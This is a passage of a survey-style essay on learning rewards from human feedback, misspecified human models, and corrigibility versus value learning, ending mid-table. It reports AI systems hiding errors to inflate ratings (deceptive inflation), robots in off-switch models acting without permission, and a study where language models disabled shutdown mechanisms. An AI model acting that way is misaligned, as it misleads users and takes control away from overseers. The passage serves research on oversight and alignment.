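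*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the noise in each feedback channel. The learner first collected feedback five times on each of four tasks with known rewards, and used it to estimate how noisy the person was. With very noisy simulated people, it then inferred new rewards much better than a learner that assumed a default noise level, and about as well as one that knew the true level.

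They also found that overestimating people's rationality does more harm than underestimating it, because the learner then treats a mistake as strong evidence of what the person wants. So a developer who can't measure the noise in people's feedback should assume there is a lot. Their calibration needs tasks with known rewards, as did the more flexible error models in the previous section.

The learner can also be wrong about the choice set. Suppose the owner was across the room and could only switch the robot off, but the learner assumes they could also have steered it around the rug. The learner will then take the button press as a sign that the owner doesn't want coffee. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies such errors in simulation, measuring how much they change the robot's confidence and how much reward the robot loses. Some errors can help, if they happen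 to make the robot more confident in the true reward. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

Extra feedback channels are most useful when their errors are unrelated, but a person with a false belief about what the AI did may make the same mistake in all of them.

### Evaluators who see only part of what an AI does

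In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze evaluators who see only part of an AI's work, such as chatbot users who don't see the web pages the chatbot read. These evaluators judge what they believe happened. Standard RLHF treats their judgments as if they were about what actually happened, so it trains the AI to do whatever looks best to them.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. Installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6. A failure is worth −5 if the error message is visible and −6 if it is hidden. Skipping the installation is worth 0. Skipped installations and hidden failures both leave the log empty. The user assumes that an empty log means a hidden failure with probability 0.2 and a skipped installation with probability 0.8, so the user values an empty log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

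| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to the user, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.2 |

RLHF would train this assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: a policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does, and the evaluator overestimates it by more. The assistant doesn't need to intend to deceive. Showing errors would look best to the user only if they believed that more than five in six empty logs meant a hidden failure.

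Distrust causes a different problem. Suppose another package always installs successfully and prints nothing by default. A quiet installation is worth 6, and one with a tedious log is worth 4. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the assistant installed anything, so the result looks worth 2. The assistant therefore learns to print the tedious log, which lowers the true reward by 2. This is *overjustification*, in which the AI gives up true reward to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. More trust wouldn't solve the problem, because if the user put the chance at 0.8, an empty log would look worth 4.8, and the assistant could get the same rating by doing nothing.

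Lang and colleagues consider the case where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. They prove that if a truly best policy doesn't look best, any worse policy that does must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Ratings or stop signals from a user who sees the same log would repeat the error. The user needs to see something new, such as the commands the assistant ran.

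### When modeling the evaluator's view helps

A learner that knows what the user believes after each log can connect the user's judgment to the imagined events instead of the real ones. The user's judgment of an empty log is then the average value of the events they think possible, weighted by probability. Let x be the value of a quiet installation and y the value of skipping it. The suspicious user's judgment gives x/3 + 2y/3 = 2. Suppose the same user later sees another empty log in a setting where they trust the assistant more. They now give installation a probability of 0.8 and value the log at 4.8, so 0.8x + 0.2y = 4.8. The only solution to both equations is x = 6 and y = 0, so the learner can infer that quiet installations are best even though the user never sees one.

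By the general theorem, feedback can't detect a change to the total rewards of the possible histories if the change averages to zero under every belief the user might form. Only changes that some reward function could produce matter here. If zero is the only such change that goes undetected, the feedback determines the totals up to a harmless constant, as it does in Lang and colleagues' own version of the quiet package.

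Hidden errors are harder because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant turned error messages off. Suppose the user always thinks there is a 10% chance that they were off. Even with a perfect model of the user, the feedback then determines only that 0.9x + 0.1y = 6, where x is the value of success with error messages on and y is its value with them off. This equation allows x = 6 and y = 6, but also x = −5 and y = 105, and an AI that maximized reward under the second pair of values would always turn error messages off.

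In four simulated versions of these examples, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that modeled the user's view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't determine which policy was best.

### Models that only have to cover the truth

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that people think in *features*, such as whether code is valid or has a security hole, since nobody forms a probability for every possible history behind a log of thousands of lines. In their model, the true value of a piece of code is the sum of its features, weighted by how much the person cares about each. The person's rating applies the same weights to the features they believe the code has.

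Suppose a reviewer gives some valid code a 5 because they miss its security hole. If they miss every such hole, their ratings contain no information about holes, and even a reward function that favors holes fits the data. But suppose they rate similar code −3 because its hole is obvious. A learner that has information about what the reviewer noticed can infer that a hole lowers the code's value by 8, so the first piece is also worth −3. The learner can therefore correct for many missed problems, as long as reviewers sometimes catch each kind and the learner has a record of when they did.

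The learner doesn't need an exact model of the reviewer's beliefs. Lang and Forré say that one model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the other allows. They prove that the learner will infer the right values if its model covers the true one and leaves no ambiguity. But a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model. A broader model is less likely to be wrong about the reviewer, but the learner may need more varied feedback to use it.

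Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of a large AI model. One copy would read everything the AI did. A second would imitate the evaluator's limited understanding, for example because it was instructed to think like a typical evaluator or because it is an earlier, less capable version. The learner would find reward weights that explain the feedback using the second copy, then apply them to the first. Lang and Forré didn't test this, and they call imitating the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part. More capable AI should help with reading the AI's work, but a weaker version of a model may not overlook the same things as a person.

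### When people say one thing and do another

Some apparent conflicts between what people say they value and how they rate answers come from misreading what they say. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, then rated answers from 21 language models. People who gave a quality high priority did not favor answers that scored higher on an automatic text measure of it, but they did favor answers from models that other participants saw as strong on it. Concrete requests were easier to interpret, since people who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their ratings.

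Other conflicts are real. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation.

Multiplying probabilities, as Jeon and colleagues do, can give a poor answer when two kinds of feedback conflict. Suppose a person's words favor toast over cake by 999 to 1, while her meals favor cake over toast by 9,999 to 1. If the learner starts with both equally likely, it ends up giving cake a probability of about 91%. Cake comes out as more likely only because there was more data about meals, even though the conflict shows that at least one of the two models of her behavior is badly wrong.

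Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method keeps both possibilities open. It simulates an AI that sometimes pursues toast and sometimes cake, in random proportions, and looks for reward functions that would explain the mixture. Pursuing any of these functions serves Alice's true reward at least as well as pursuing the worse of the two original ones. In a simulated kitchen, an AI that used this method and also avoided closing off options usually made dough, which it could use for either dish, and then stopped.

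But staying neutral also assumes that the right behavior lies somewhere between what Alice says and what she does. In another test, her words and actions both also suggested a mild liking for pasta. If her words about toast and her habit of eating cake are both misleading, she may want pasta, and the AI has already used up the flour. A variant of the method allows for this and saves the flour, but then the AI makes nothing.

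Language models already differ in how they resolve conflicts between a person's past choices and that person's instructions. Ellis and Huang gave models both and looked at the cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. The experiment can't show which model was right about what people wanted, because it used their later choices as the correct answers, and some of those choices may have been mistakes.

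No method can resolve these conflicts from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to everything a person does, including what they say. The AI could ask Alice which she really wants, but her answer helps only if the AI assumes that what she says after thinking about it matters more than what she eats.

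## The case for corrigibility or instruction-following instead

An AI that does what Alice asks doesn't have to work out whether she wants toast or cake. It brings cake when she asks for it and takes it away if she changes her mind. Some researchers therefore doubt that the mathematics of reward ambiguity or models of human error should be the top research priority. Both matter most if an AI will maximize a learned reward function with nobody to correct it, and these researchers would rather not build such an AI.

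### Does a very capable AI need the right reward function?

Rohin Shah's *Value Learning*, a series of essays from 2018 and 2019, examines a common argument for ambitious value learning:

1. People can't exploit an AI much more intelligent than they are, because it would find and fix any inconsistency in its choices before they did.
2. An agent with no such inconsistencies acts as if it were maximizing the average value of some *utility function*, which scores outcomes much as a reward function scores steps.
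3. Maximizing even a slightly wrong utility function can lead to catastrophe.
4. The only way to make such an AI safe is therefore to give it the right utility function.

Shah is pessimistic that anyone can infer the right utility function, because that requires a model of human mistakes. Human behavior alone can't provide one, and any model people write down will be too simple. The utility function would also have to be right in situations nobody has imagined yet. Building an AI that only matches human performance wouldn't help for long, because surpassing it is profitable and others would do so by less safe means.

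Shah responds that step 2 is true but uninformative, because every agent maximizes some utility function. You can construct one for any agent by giving a score of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else, much as Armstrong and Mindermann did for their greedy pair. This works even for a calculator, which nobody considers dangerous. Intelligence alone therefore doesn't force an AI to pursue long-term goals.

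Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, expects developers to build goal-directed AI by default because it is economically efficient. But they could choose to build something else, such as an AI that takes requests in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. Such an AI wouldn't stop its user from changing a request, because it would understand that the user wouldn't want to be stopped. Shah had worked on learning human biases in the belief that safety meant finding the right utility function, but became less excited about that work after questioning the belief.

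Shah compares ambitious value learning to programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. The programmer would have to predict every gust of wind and every other car, and small errors would add up. A car with sensors can correct its course, and an AI that keeps getting information from people can likewise adjust as their wants change. Shah notes that the comparison is imperfect because the car's programmer knows the destination, while people are still working out what they want.

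### Why uncertainty about the goal is not enough

An AI that is unsure what people want seems to have a reason to accept correction. The off-switch game is a simple model of this. Suppose a robot thinks that an action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If its owner knows the true value and will switch it off whenever the action is bad, letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving the decision to the owner.

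This changes if the owner makes mistakes. Say that the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and that the owner decides wrongly with probability e. Acting immediately is worth 20p − 10, and letting the owner decide is worth 10p − 10e. Leaving the decision to the owner is better than acting only if

1 − p > e,

which means that the robot is more likely to be wrong than the owner is. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan, with an owner who errs 10% of the time, will act without asking. If the owner presses the off switch anyway, the robot's confidence falls only to 68%, so it carries on.

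*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* tests two other assumptions of the game. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows.) One is that the game has a single round. If it has 100 rounds and the owner orders a shutdown after the first proposal, the robot learns that this proposal was bad. But it may find a good one in the other 99 rounds, so it pauses instead of shutting down. Letting the owner choose between "wait" and "shut down" solves this.

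The other assumption is that asking has no drawbacks. A household robot that asked for permission before picking up each mug would be useless, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking. The essay describes it as somewhat reassuring that its disobedient robots mostly pause or act cautiously. A commenter replied that even an irrational owner would cause little trouble if the robot knew exactly how the owner was irrational, and that the real danger is a wrong model of the owner.

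In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah objects that an AI with nothing left to learn maximizes the average of the utility functions it still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an AI that gives a probability of 60% to U₁ and 40% to U₂ maximizes 0.6U₁ + 0.4U₂. If this single function is wrong, the AI no longer has any reason to listen to humans. Michael Cohen observes in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* that uncertainty makes an AI cautious only when the AI expects to learn more.

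In the discussion below Cohen's post, Shah gave two deeper reasons for doubt. First, it is hard to ensure that the AI's list of possible utility functions includes the true one. Second, no fact about the world determines how strongly an observation supports one utility function over another, so developers can't be sure they have set this correctly. Without these problems, Shah would accept an AI that maximized its final estimate, even though it would resist shutdown. An AI that is uncertain about its goal therefore still needs a correct behavior model.

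Cohen suggested that the data might have to identify the best policy before the AI stops learning. Shah thought this was too strict, because a household robot can clean well enough without knowing the best cleaning schedule.

### Learning only what people are trying to do now

Narrow value learning means learning only a person's immediate aims. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano argues that this approach is probably less limited than it seems. It seems limited because people will eventually want to use AI for long-term plans far better than their own, and that appears to require knowing what they want in the long term.

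People have many aims that are useful whatever their final goals are, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and understanding the world better. An AI could use its full ingenuity to pursue these aims and leave people to decide how to use the results. It could also help them decide by catching errors in their reasoning. With enough such help, people might be able to make and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves.

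Such an AI would still need to understand what it means for people to be in control, but it wouldn't have to settle questions on which people's own intuitions conflict. It could also keep asking as circumstances changed. This would make reward ambiguity less dangerous, because the errors Skalse and colleagues describe appear when an AI uses an old reward function in a new environment without collecting new data. Christiano expects narrow value learning to make controlling even superintelligent AI much easier, but says researchers don't yet understand well how the two are related.

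### Doing what people say

Instruction-following requires even less knowledge of what people want. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024) applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and think about anything. The AI learns what people usually mean by their words. Its only motive is to carry out the instructions of its *principal*, the person in charge, including future instructions. Herd calls this "do what I mean and check".

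A corrigible or instruction-following AI is meant to act like a good employee. If the boss asks for more sales of one product, a good employee doesn't get them by taking customers from the company's other product, because the boss probably wouldn't want that. The employee also doesn't clear the boss's calendar for a month without asking, even if they are sure the boss secretly wants a vacation.

Herd sees two main advantages. People don't have to solve ethics before they build the AI, because they can decide what to do as they go. They can also use the AI to improve its own alignment by telling it to be honest, asking how it would interpret various commands, and retraining it if the answers look wrong. This requires an AI that is honest enough to begin with. It also requires AI to improve slowly, over months or years, so that people have time to ask.

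An AI that took obedience to an extreme could still be dangerous. It might seize power to make sure it could carry out every future command, or resist shutdown because it couldn't obey commands once it was off. Herd considers these serious problems, but hopes people can use the AI's help to solve them while it is still too weak to do much harm.

### Why obedience may tolerate more error

Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a kind of obedience that avoids this extreme. The AI rejects any action that doesn't follow its instructions, but it doesn't try to maximize how much it obeys over time. Carlsmith compares this to a person who refuses to lie now, even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. Similarly, the AI would obey an order to shut down even though it could then never obey another.

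Carlsmith accepts that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible could produce a world that people would find worthless. But this is mainly a problem for a *sovereign* AI, one that people trust to shape the future even though it won't accept correction. An AI that follows instructions can have strange motives as long as it obeys, or at least doesn't seize power, in the situations it actually meets. Similarly, image classifiers don't recognize cats the way people do, and specially altered pictures can fool them, but they are reliable enough to use.

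This tolerance shrinks when the instruction is to achieve as much as possible. Suppose an AI considers 10,000 plans that seem to follow its instructions and has misjudged ten of them. If it picks one at random, the chance of a bad plan is 0.1%. But if it has to make as much money as possible, and the ten bad plans are the most profitable because they break the rules, it will pick a bad one. Shah mentions a compromise called a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best few percent of options. If it chose from the top 1%, or 100 plans, it would pick a bad one 10% of the time.

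Carlsmith recognizes the same danger. If an AI pursues a long-term goal and its instructions forbid lying, it may find an equally harmful plan that involves no lies. The AI will also break the ban when the stakes are high if the ban has too little weight, but it may become obsessed with tiny risks of breaking it if the weight is absolute. Carlsmith therefore recommends giving such bans strong but limited weight and restricting what the AI can do. Carlsmith still thinks relying on AI that has strange motives and is smarter than people would be extremely dangerous, and wants any such period to be short.

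### Making correction the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) goes further and proposes an AI whose only goal is to keep its principal able to understand, direct and correct it. An AI with any other goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal. This one would protect itself only because the principal might need it, and would stop doing so when told to shut down. Potham and Harms also suggest that corrigibility could reinforce itself, because an AI with this goal has a reason to fix whatever makes it hard to correct.

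In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the AI notices an open refrigerator, closes the door and tells the principal. If the door was left open by mistake, the food would spoil permanently, whereas food that stays cold can be warmed up later. In another example, the principal orders the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the AI gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the AI is pursuing a goal of its own. The table extends the pantry example to the other approaches.

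| Approach | What the AI tries to do | What it might do about the pantry |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious value learning | Bring about what the person wants in the long run | Give the cans away, if it infers that the person would prefer this |
| Narrow value learning | Serve the person's current aims | Learn that the person is moving out, and help to empty the pantry |
| Instruction-following | Do what the person asks, as they mean it | Ask whether "all" includes unopened cans if this is unclear, then throw the food away |
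| Corrigibility as the only goal | Keep the person able to understand, direct and correct it | Point out that this is hard to undo, then throw the food away |

The last two approaches are similar, and Herd thinks they may be nearly identical once the principal has given the AI sensible standing instructions. The main difference is that a corrigible AI would look for its own flaws and report them without being asked.

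Potham and Harms present a research plan and report no experiments. They propose training language models, ranging from about 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to be purely corrigible, and checking whether the trait persists as model size increases. In another test, a principal would tell such a model to be helpful and honest with users, and later give it a conflicting order. The model should follow the new order.

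### Do current models accept correction?

Training a model to follow instructions doesn't guarantee that it will let people stop it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they could finish. Several leading models of the time sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when their instructions told them not to interfere with it. In one setup, the rate of sabotage reached 97%. The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Models were also less likely to obey it when it appeared in the system prompt, even though developers usually put their standing rules there.

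The experiment doesn't show how often models disobey in ordinary use, because its setting was artificial. The result fits Carlsmith's observation that AI misbehavior has so far mostly served goals that people can recognize, such as completing a task. Even a goal like this is a problem for any plan that relies on obedience, because an order to stop has to override the AI's drive to finish. Obedience may be easier to specify than human values, but developers still have to get the AI to adopt it.

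### Telling help from manipulation

The strongest philosophical objection is that obedience brings back the problem of human error. An AI that talks to its principal influences what the principal will ask for. *New year, new research agenda post*, which defends a version of ambitious value learning, argues that it is hard to avoid manipulation without sophisticated value learning. Calling something manipulation implies that some of the choices it produces don't reflect what the person wants. An AI that assumes people can't be manipulated will therefore treat their high ratings of deception as evidence that they want to be deceived.

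The person in the earlier example orders salad from a printed menu but cake when the cakes are on display. An AI that decides how to take the order can therefore get either answer. Showing the cakes may give the person useful information or exploit an impulse. Asking for confirmation doesn't help, because the person will confirm the order while looking at the cakes. The AI needs to know which order is the mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't learn this from behavior alone.

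Developers could tell the AI always to use the printed menu. They would then have to judge for themselves what counts as a mistake, which is much easier for lunch than for everything an AI might say to its principal. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* adds that people will need their AI to protect them from manipulation by other people's AI. Their AI would have to distinguish manipulation from honest discussion, and an AI that can do this would nearly be able to help people reason well. Shah agreed that the problem seems hard and that researchers had not yet tackled it.

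Ordering an AI to tell the truth is not a complete solution either. A commenter on Herd's post pointed out that raters may reward answers they like, even when they have asked for honest ones. The AI would then learn to please them and might believe it was being truthful. This is close to the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe.

The best reply is that an obedient AI needs a much rougher model of human error than an AI that maximizes human values. Carlsmith expects that people can identify many of the most dangerous behaviors in advance, such as resisting shutdown, and explicitly forbid them. People can also correct many misunderstandings by repeating what they meant. The remaining problem is subtle influence over what people want, because the person giving the corrections may have been misled.

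### Does caution already require human values?

Stuart Armstrong doubts that an AI can even be cautious without knowing most of what people value. To make a cup of tea safely, it has to judge which side effects are acceptable. He thinks an AI that could do this would already know so much about human preferences that full alignment would require little more.

The researcher Steven Byrnes replied by imagining a personal assistant. An employer might ask the assistant to help where possible, avoid anything the employer would find catastrophic, and do nothing when in doubt. This seems manageable, since the assistant can ask questions and stick to actions that several kinds of evidence support. Turning the employer's preferences into a utility function and maximizing it in every possible situation would be far harder, and small mistakes would be more dangerous. Byrnes also argued that an AI could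 learn from many videos what people generally find acceptable, and that making it want to respect those norms would then be no harder for complicated norms than for simple ones.

Armstrong answered with a case that has no obviously cautious option. In it, an AI knows that its actions will affect which of two new AI designs people deploy, and either design would take the world into unknown territory. Byrnes thinks the AI should treat this as unacceptable and ask its supervisor. Another participant warned that an AI searching for plans that barely satisfy a list of written rules will find plans that break the unwritten ones.

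Byrnes's reply works well for familiar tasks, where doing nothing is safe and people know what they find acceptable. Armstrong's objection is more serious for an AI that helps design new technology or institutions, where people have no settled norms for it to learn. For such work the AI needs human guidance, and the quality of the result depends on the people who guide it.

### Who gives the instructions?

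An obedient AI can do great harm if the wrong person controls it. Herd concedes that instruction-following makes this problem worse, and thinks people will most likely solve the technical problem but fail to manage the political one. Countries and individuals would compete to control the most powerful systems, and vicious people might win. If many people each controlled an AI that could improve itself, one of them might order it to take over the world before someone else did. Herd hopes that only a few groups will have such AI and that they will be sensible enough to ask it for advice.

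The problem is especially clear for an AI whose only goal is corrigibility. Potham and Harms count it as a failure if the AI refuses to write Holocaust denial for its principal. They propose certifying principals, auditing them and holding them legally responsible. They also propose technical limits on some harmful actions, but the AI would then have to put those limits ahead of its principal's orders.

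Giving an AI values instead of making it obedient doesn't remove the struggle for power, because someone has to decide whose values it learns. Carlsmith adds that even a sovereign AI with perfect values would probably take over the world, though it would use its power well. Commercial pressure also favors obedience. A commenter on Herd's post argued that most customers want an AI that helps with their own projects, and wouldn't pay for one that worked on whatever was best for humanity.

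In the discussion below Shah's essay, the researcher Wei Dai raised the related concern that if people remain in charge, their AI inherits their weaknesses, including corruption, poor cooperation and value changes they would later regret. Shah replied that any goal people give an AI comes from people too. Dai answered that the goal could come from *idealized* people, meaning a model of how people would judge if they were better informed and less corruptible. Shah suggested that real people could tell an obedient AI to follow that model. But they might already be corrupted by the time AI could compute it, and Shah agreed that an AI built from the start to follow idealized people could avoid this.

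Dai considered both approaches about equally unpromising. Theories of agents with explicit goals already exist, whereas a theory of corrigibility might not be possible. Shah was more optimistic, because a solution without a formal theory would probably be good enough and there might not be time for anything better.

### The case for learning values anyway

*New year, new research agenda post* accepts that putting people in control could work, but warns that every approach simplifies human psychology somewhere. Each simplification can cause failures in unusual cases, and at some point fixing those failures one by one takes longer than solving value learning.

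According to the essay, value learning should also cost little once researchers understand it. An AI could learn about people mostly from the data it already uses to learn about the world, without a huge amount of expensive feedback. That would keep developers of safe AI from falling behind less careful competitors.

Its proposed method starts with many predictive models of the world, some simple and some very detailed, each with a guess about what a person values. The AI scores the models using labeled examples and a set of starting rules, then uses the best ones to judge possible plans. It also looks for how people want to be modeled and adjusts the rules to match. For example, a model may accurately predict that a smoker wants cigarettes, while the smoker would like others to treat this as an addiction. The AI would give that wish some weight and repeat the process.

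This is a possible answer to Steinhardt and Evans's case of Bob, in which a wrong theory of Bob's values perfectly predicts his smoking. But the AI has to decide which of Bob's statements express how he wants others to see him, and that requires another assumption about people. The essay acknowledges such gaps, which it calls miracles, and says that nobody knows how to do value learning even with unlimited computing power.

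The essay gave a 50% chance that superintelligent AI would arrive between 2031 and 2049, and would favor trying to put people in control if it were coming very soon. AI has advanced so quickly since then that this condition looks much closer to being met. Obedient AI could also be a first step toward learning values. Herd wants people to use it to get through the near future while they take their time deciding what to do about the long term, and Carlsmith wants its help deciding whether to build a sovereign AI at all.

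## How far a wrong model of the person distorts the learned reward

If an AI maximizes a learned reward, it matters a great deal whether small errors in its model of the person cause only small errors in the reward. Two groups of researchers have studied this question mathematically and reached seemingly opposite answers.

### When better models give better rewards

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives the more hopeful answer. The learner in the paper knows the reward function except for one or more numbers, written θ. It picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely under its model of the person. Hong and colleagues ask how far this estimate can be from the true value, θ\*.

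They measure how wrong the model is by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

Here p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and q(a) is the probability the model gives that action for someone with the true reward. The sum runs over all actions. The divergence is zero if the model's predictions are exactly right and grows as they get worse.

In the lunch example, the person would be better off with salad by 0.65, but an impulse worth 1.5 makes them pick cake 70% of the time. A model without the impulse predicts they would pick it only 34% of the time. The KL divergence between the actual and predicted choices is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.34) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.66), or about 0.27.

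The main theorem limits the error in the estimate θ′:

average of (θ′ − θ\*)² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The average on the left is over the datasets the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the situations the person encounters. The number c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. Both the person and the model must satisfy this assumption. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it must not become more likely again as θ rises further.

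The assumption holds in the lunch example. If the difference between the dishes must lie between −1 and 1, then c is about 0.07 and the theorem allows a squared error of up to about 7.6. The actual squared error is 1.5², or 2.25. With an impulse of 0.15 instead of 1.5, the learned difference would be wrong by only 0.15. Researchers who model human mistakes hope for this kind of steady improvement. But because the bound applies to the squared error, cutting the KL divergence to a quarter only halves the limit on the error itself.

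Strong log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give the example of a nine-square grid where moving up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Moving up is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also prove that a wrong discount factor increases the KL divergence at most in proportion to the error. If the person uses γ and the learner assumes γ′, the divergence is at most

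2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

This limit can be too large to be reassuring. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it is 1,500, whereas a model that gave all five actions the same probability would never have a divergence above 1.6. The real divergence may well be small, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

### A tiny error in exactly the wrong place

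Hong and colleagues also prove a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any model, data set and margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that margin of the model's predictions in every situation, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

Suppose a person can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1. Low settings are better if θ is near 0, and high settings are better if θ is near 1. The learner observes a single setting, very close to the top, and infers that θ is near 1. θ is actually near 0, but the person has a quirk that makes settings in a tiny window around the observed one a billion times more likely. If the window is a trillionth of the dial wide, the person picks a setting inside it less than once in a thousand tries. The learner's model of the person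 omits this quirk, so its predictions are still almost perfect, but the learner has drawn the wrong conclusion from the one choice it observed.

This can happen only if the quirk is exactly where the data are. Hong and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice, and strong log-concavity rules it out.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Their experiments tested whether the reward error jumps suddenly under more natural biases. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal with an unknown reward or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Lava lay along the way, and each move had a 30% chance of going in a different direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated this chance and walked past the lava too readily, so a learner that didn't account for their overconfidence would tend to overestimate the goal's reward. Others were shortsighted and settled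 for the waypoint. With both biases, the reward error grew at most in proportion to the KL divergence.

They found the same pattern in a version of *Lunar Lander* where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues also recorded flights by 10 human volunteers and trained a program to imitate them. The volunteers tended not to allow for gravity properly, and they often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation program. As the model became more human, the learner's estimate of the pad's position improved, and no small error in the model led to a terrible estimate.

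This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. The researchers improved the model by mixing in the behavior it was supposed to predict, so it moved straight toward the right answer. Someone who improves a model without knowing the right answer may fix one mistake and introduce another. The learner also had to find only one number, from 32 candidates in *Lunar Lander* and 64 in the grid worlds. Hong and colleagues assume that the data always identify the reward, and call the question of ambiguity "orthogonal" to their work, but Skalse and Abate's results show that ambiguity and the effects of a wrong model are closely connected.

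### What counts as a similar reward

Comparing reward numbers directly can mislead, as Arora and Doshi warned. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers but leaves every decision the same. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same outcome are very close, but they lead to opposite decisions.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of measures that avoid this problem. The version that Skalse and Abate use compares two reward functions in three steps:

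1. For each reward function, consider every function that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn it into. Pick the smallest, meaning the one whose squared rewards have the lowest sum.
2. Divide all its rewards by the square root of that sum, so that the overall scale no longer matters.
3. Subtract one result from the other, square the differences, add them up, take the square root and halve it.

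The *STARC distance* is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In the lunch example, the first two steps turn every reward function that favors cake into about 0.71 for cake and −0.71 for salad. The learner that ignores the impulse prefers the wrong dish, so its reward function is at a distance of 1 from the true one.

A small STARC distance between the learned and true rewards limits how much true reward an AI can lose by following the learned one in the environment for which the distance was calculated. If the AI switches to a policy that scores at least as high on the learned reward, its loss of true reward, as a share of the largest possible loss, is at most a constant times the distance. A large distance guarantees that some such switch would lose a lot of true reward. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs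 of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for one STARC measure and 0.78 for EPIC, the most widely used alternative.

A distance of 0.5 is easy to achieve, because a learner that ignores the data and reports a reward of zero for everything is never further than 0.5 from the true reward.

### Which mistakes the common models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines when a learner with a wrong model of the person still gets exactly the right policies. A learner that assumes the person is optimal tolerates no error in that model. If the learned reward has to rank every policy correctly, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality tolerates a wrong temperature but no other error.

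The Boltzmann model does much better if the learned reward only has to lead to the correct optimal policy. It then works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. For example, with an impulse of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the person at lunch would choose cake 46% of the time. The learner would underestimate their preference for salad, but it would still order salad. Many everyday biases may therefore do no harm, as long as they don't change a person's most common choice.

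These guarantees require the learner to know the person's discount factor and how the environment works. Skalse and Abate proved that if the learner is wrong about either, it may not find the best policy. Their next paper showed that even a small error can lead to dissimilar policies, contrary to what they had presumed.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This guarantee is no better than that of a learner that assigns zero reward to everything. The result holds in every environment where actions make a difference, and for every behavior model in which potential shaping leaves behavior unchanged, which includes all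 the common ones.

Suppose that people discount at 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98. The two commuters in this table have very different rewards:

| | First commuter | Second commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 5 | 5 |
| Home to café | 0 | −990 |
| Café to office | 10 | 1,010 |
| Value of the detour at 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Value of the detour at 0.98 | 9.8 | −0.2 |

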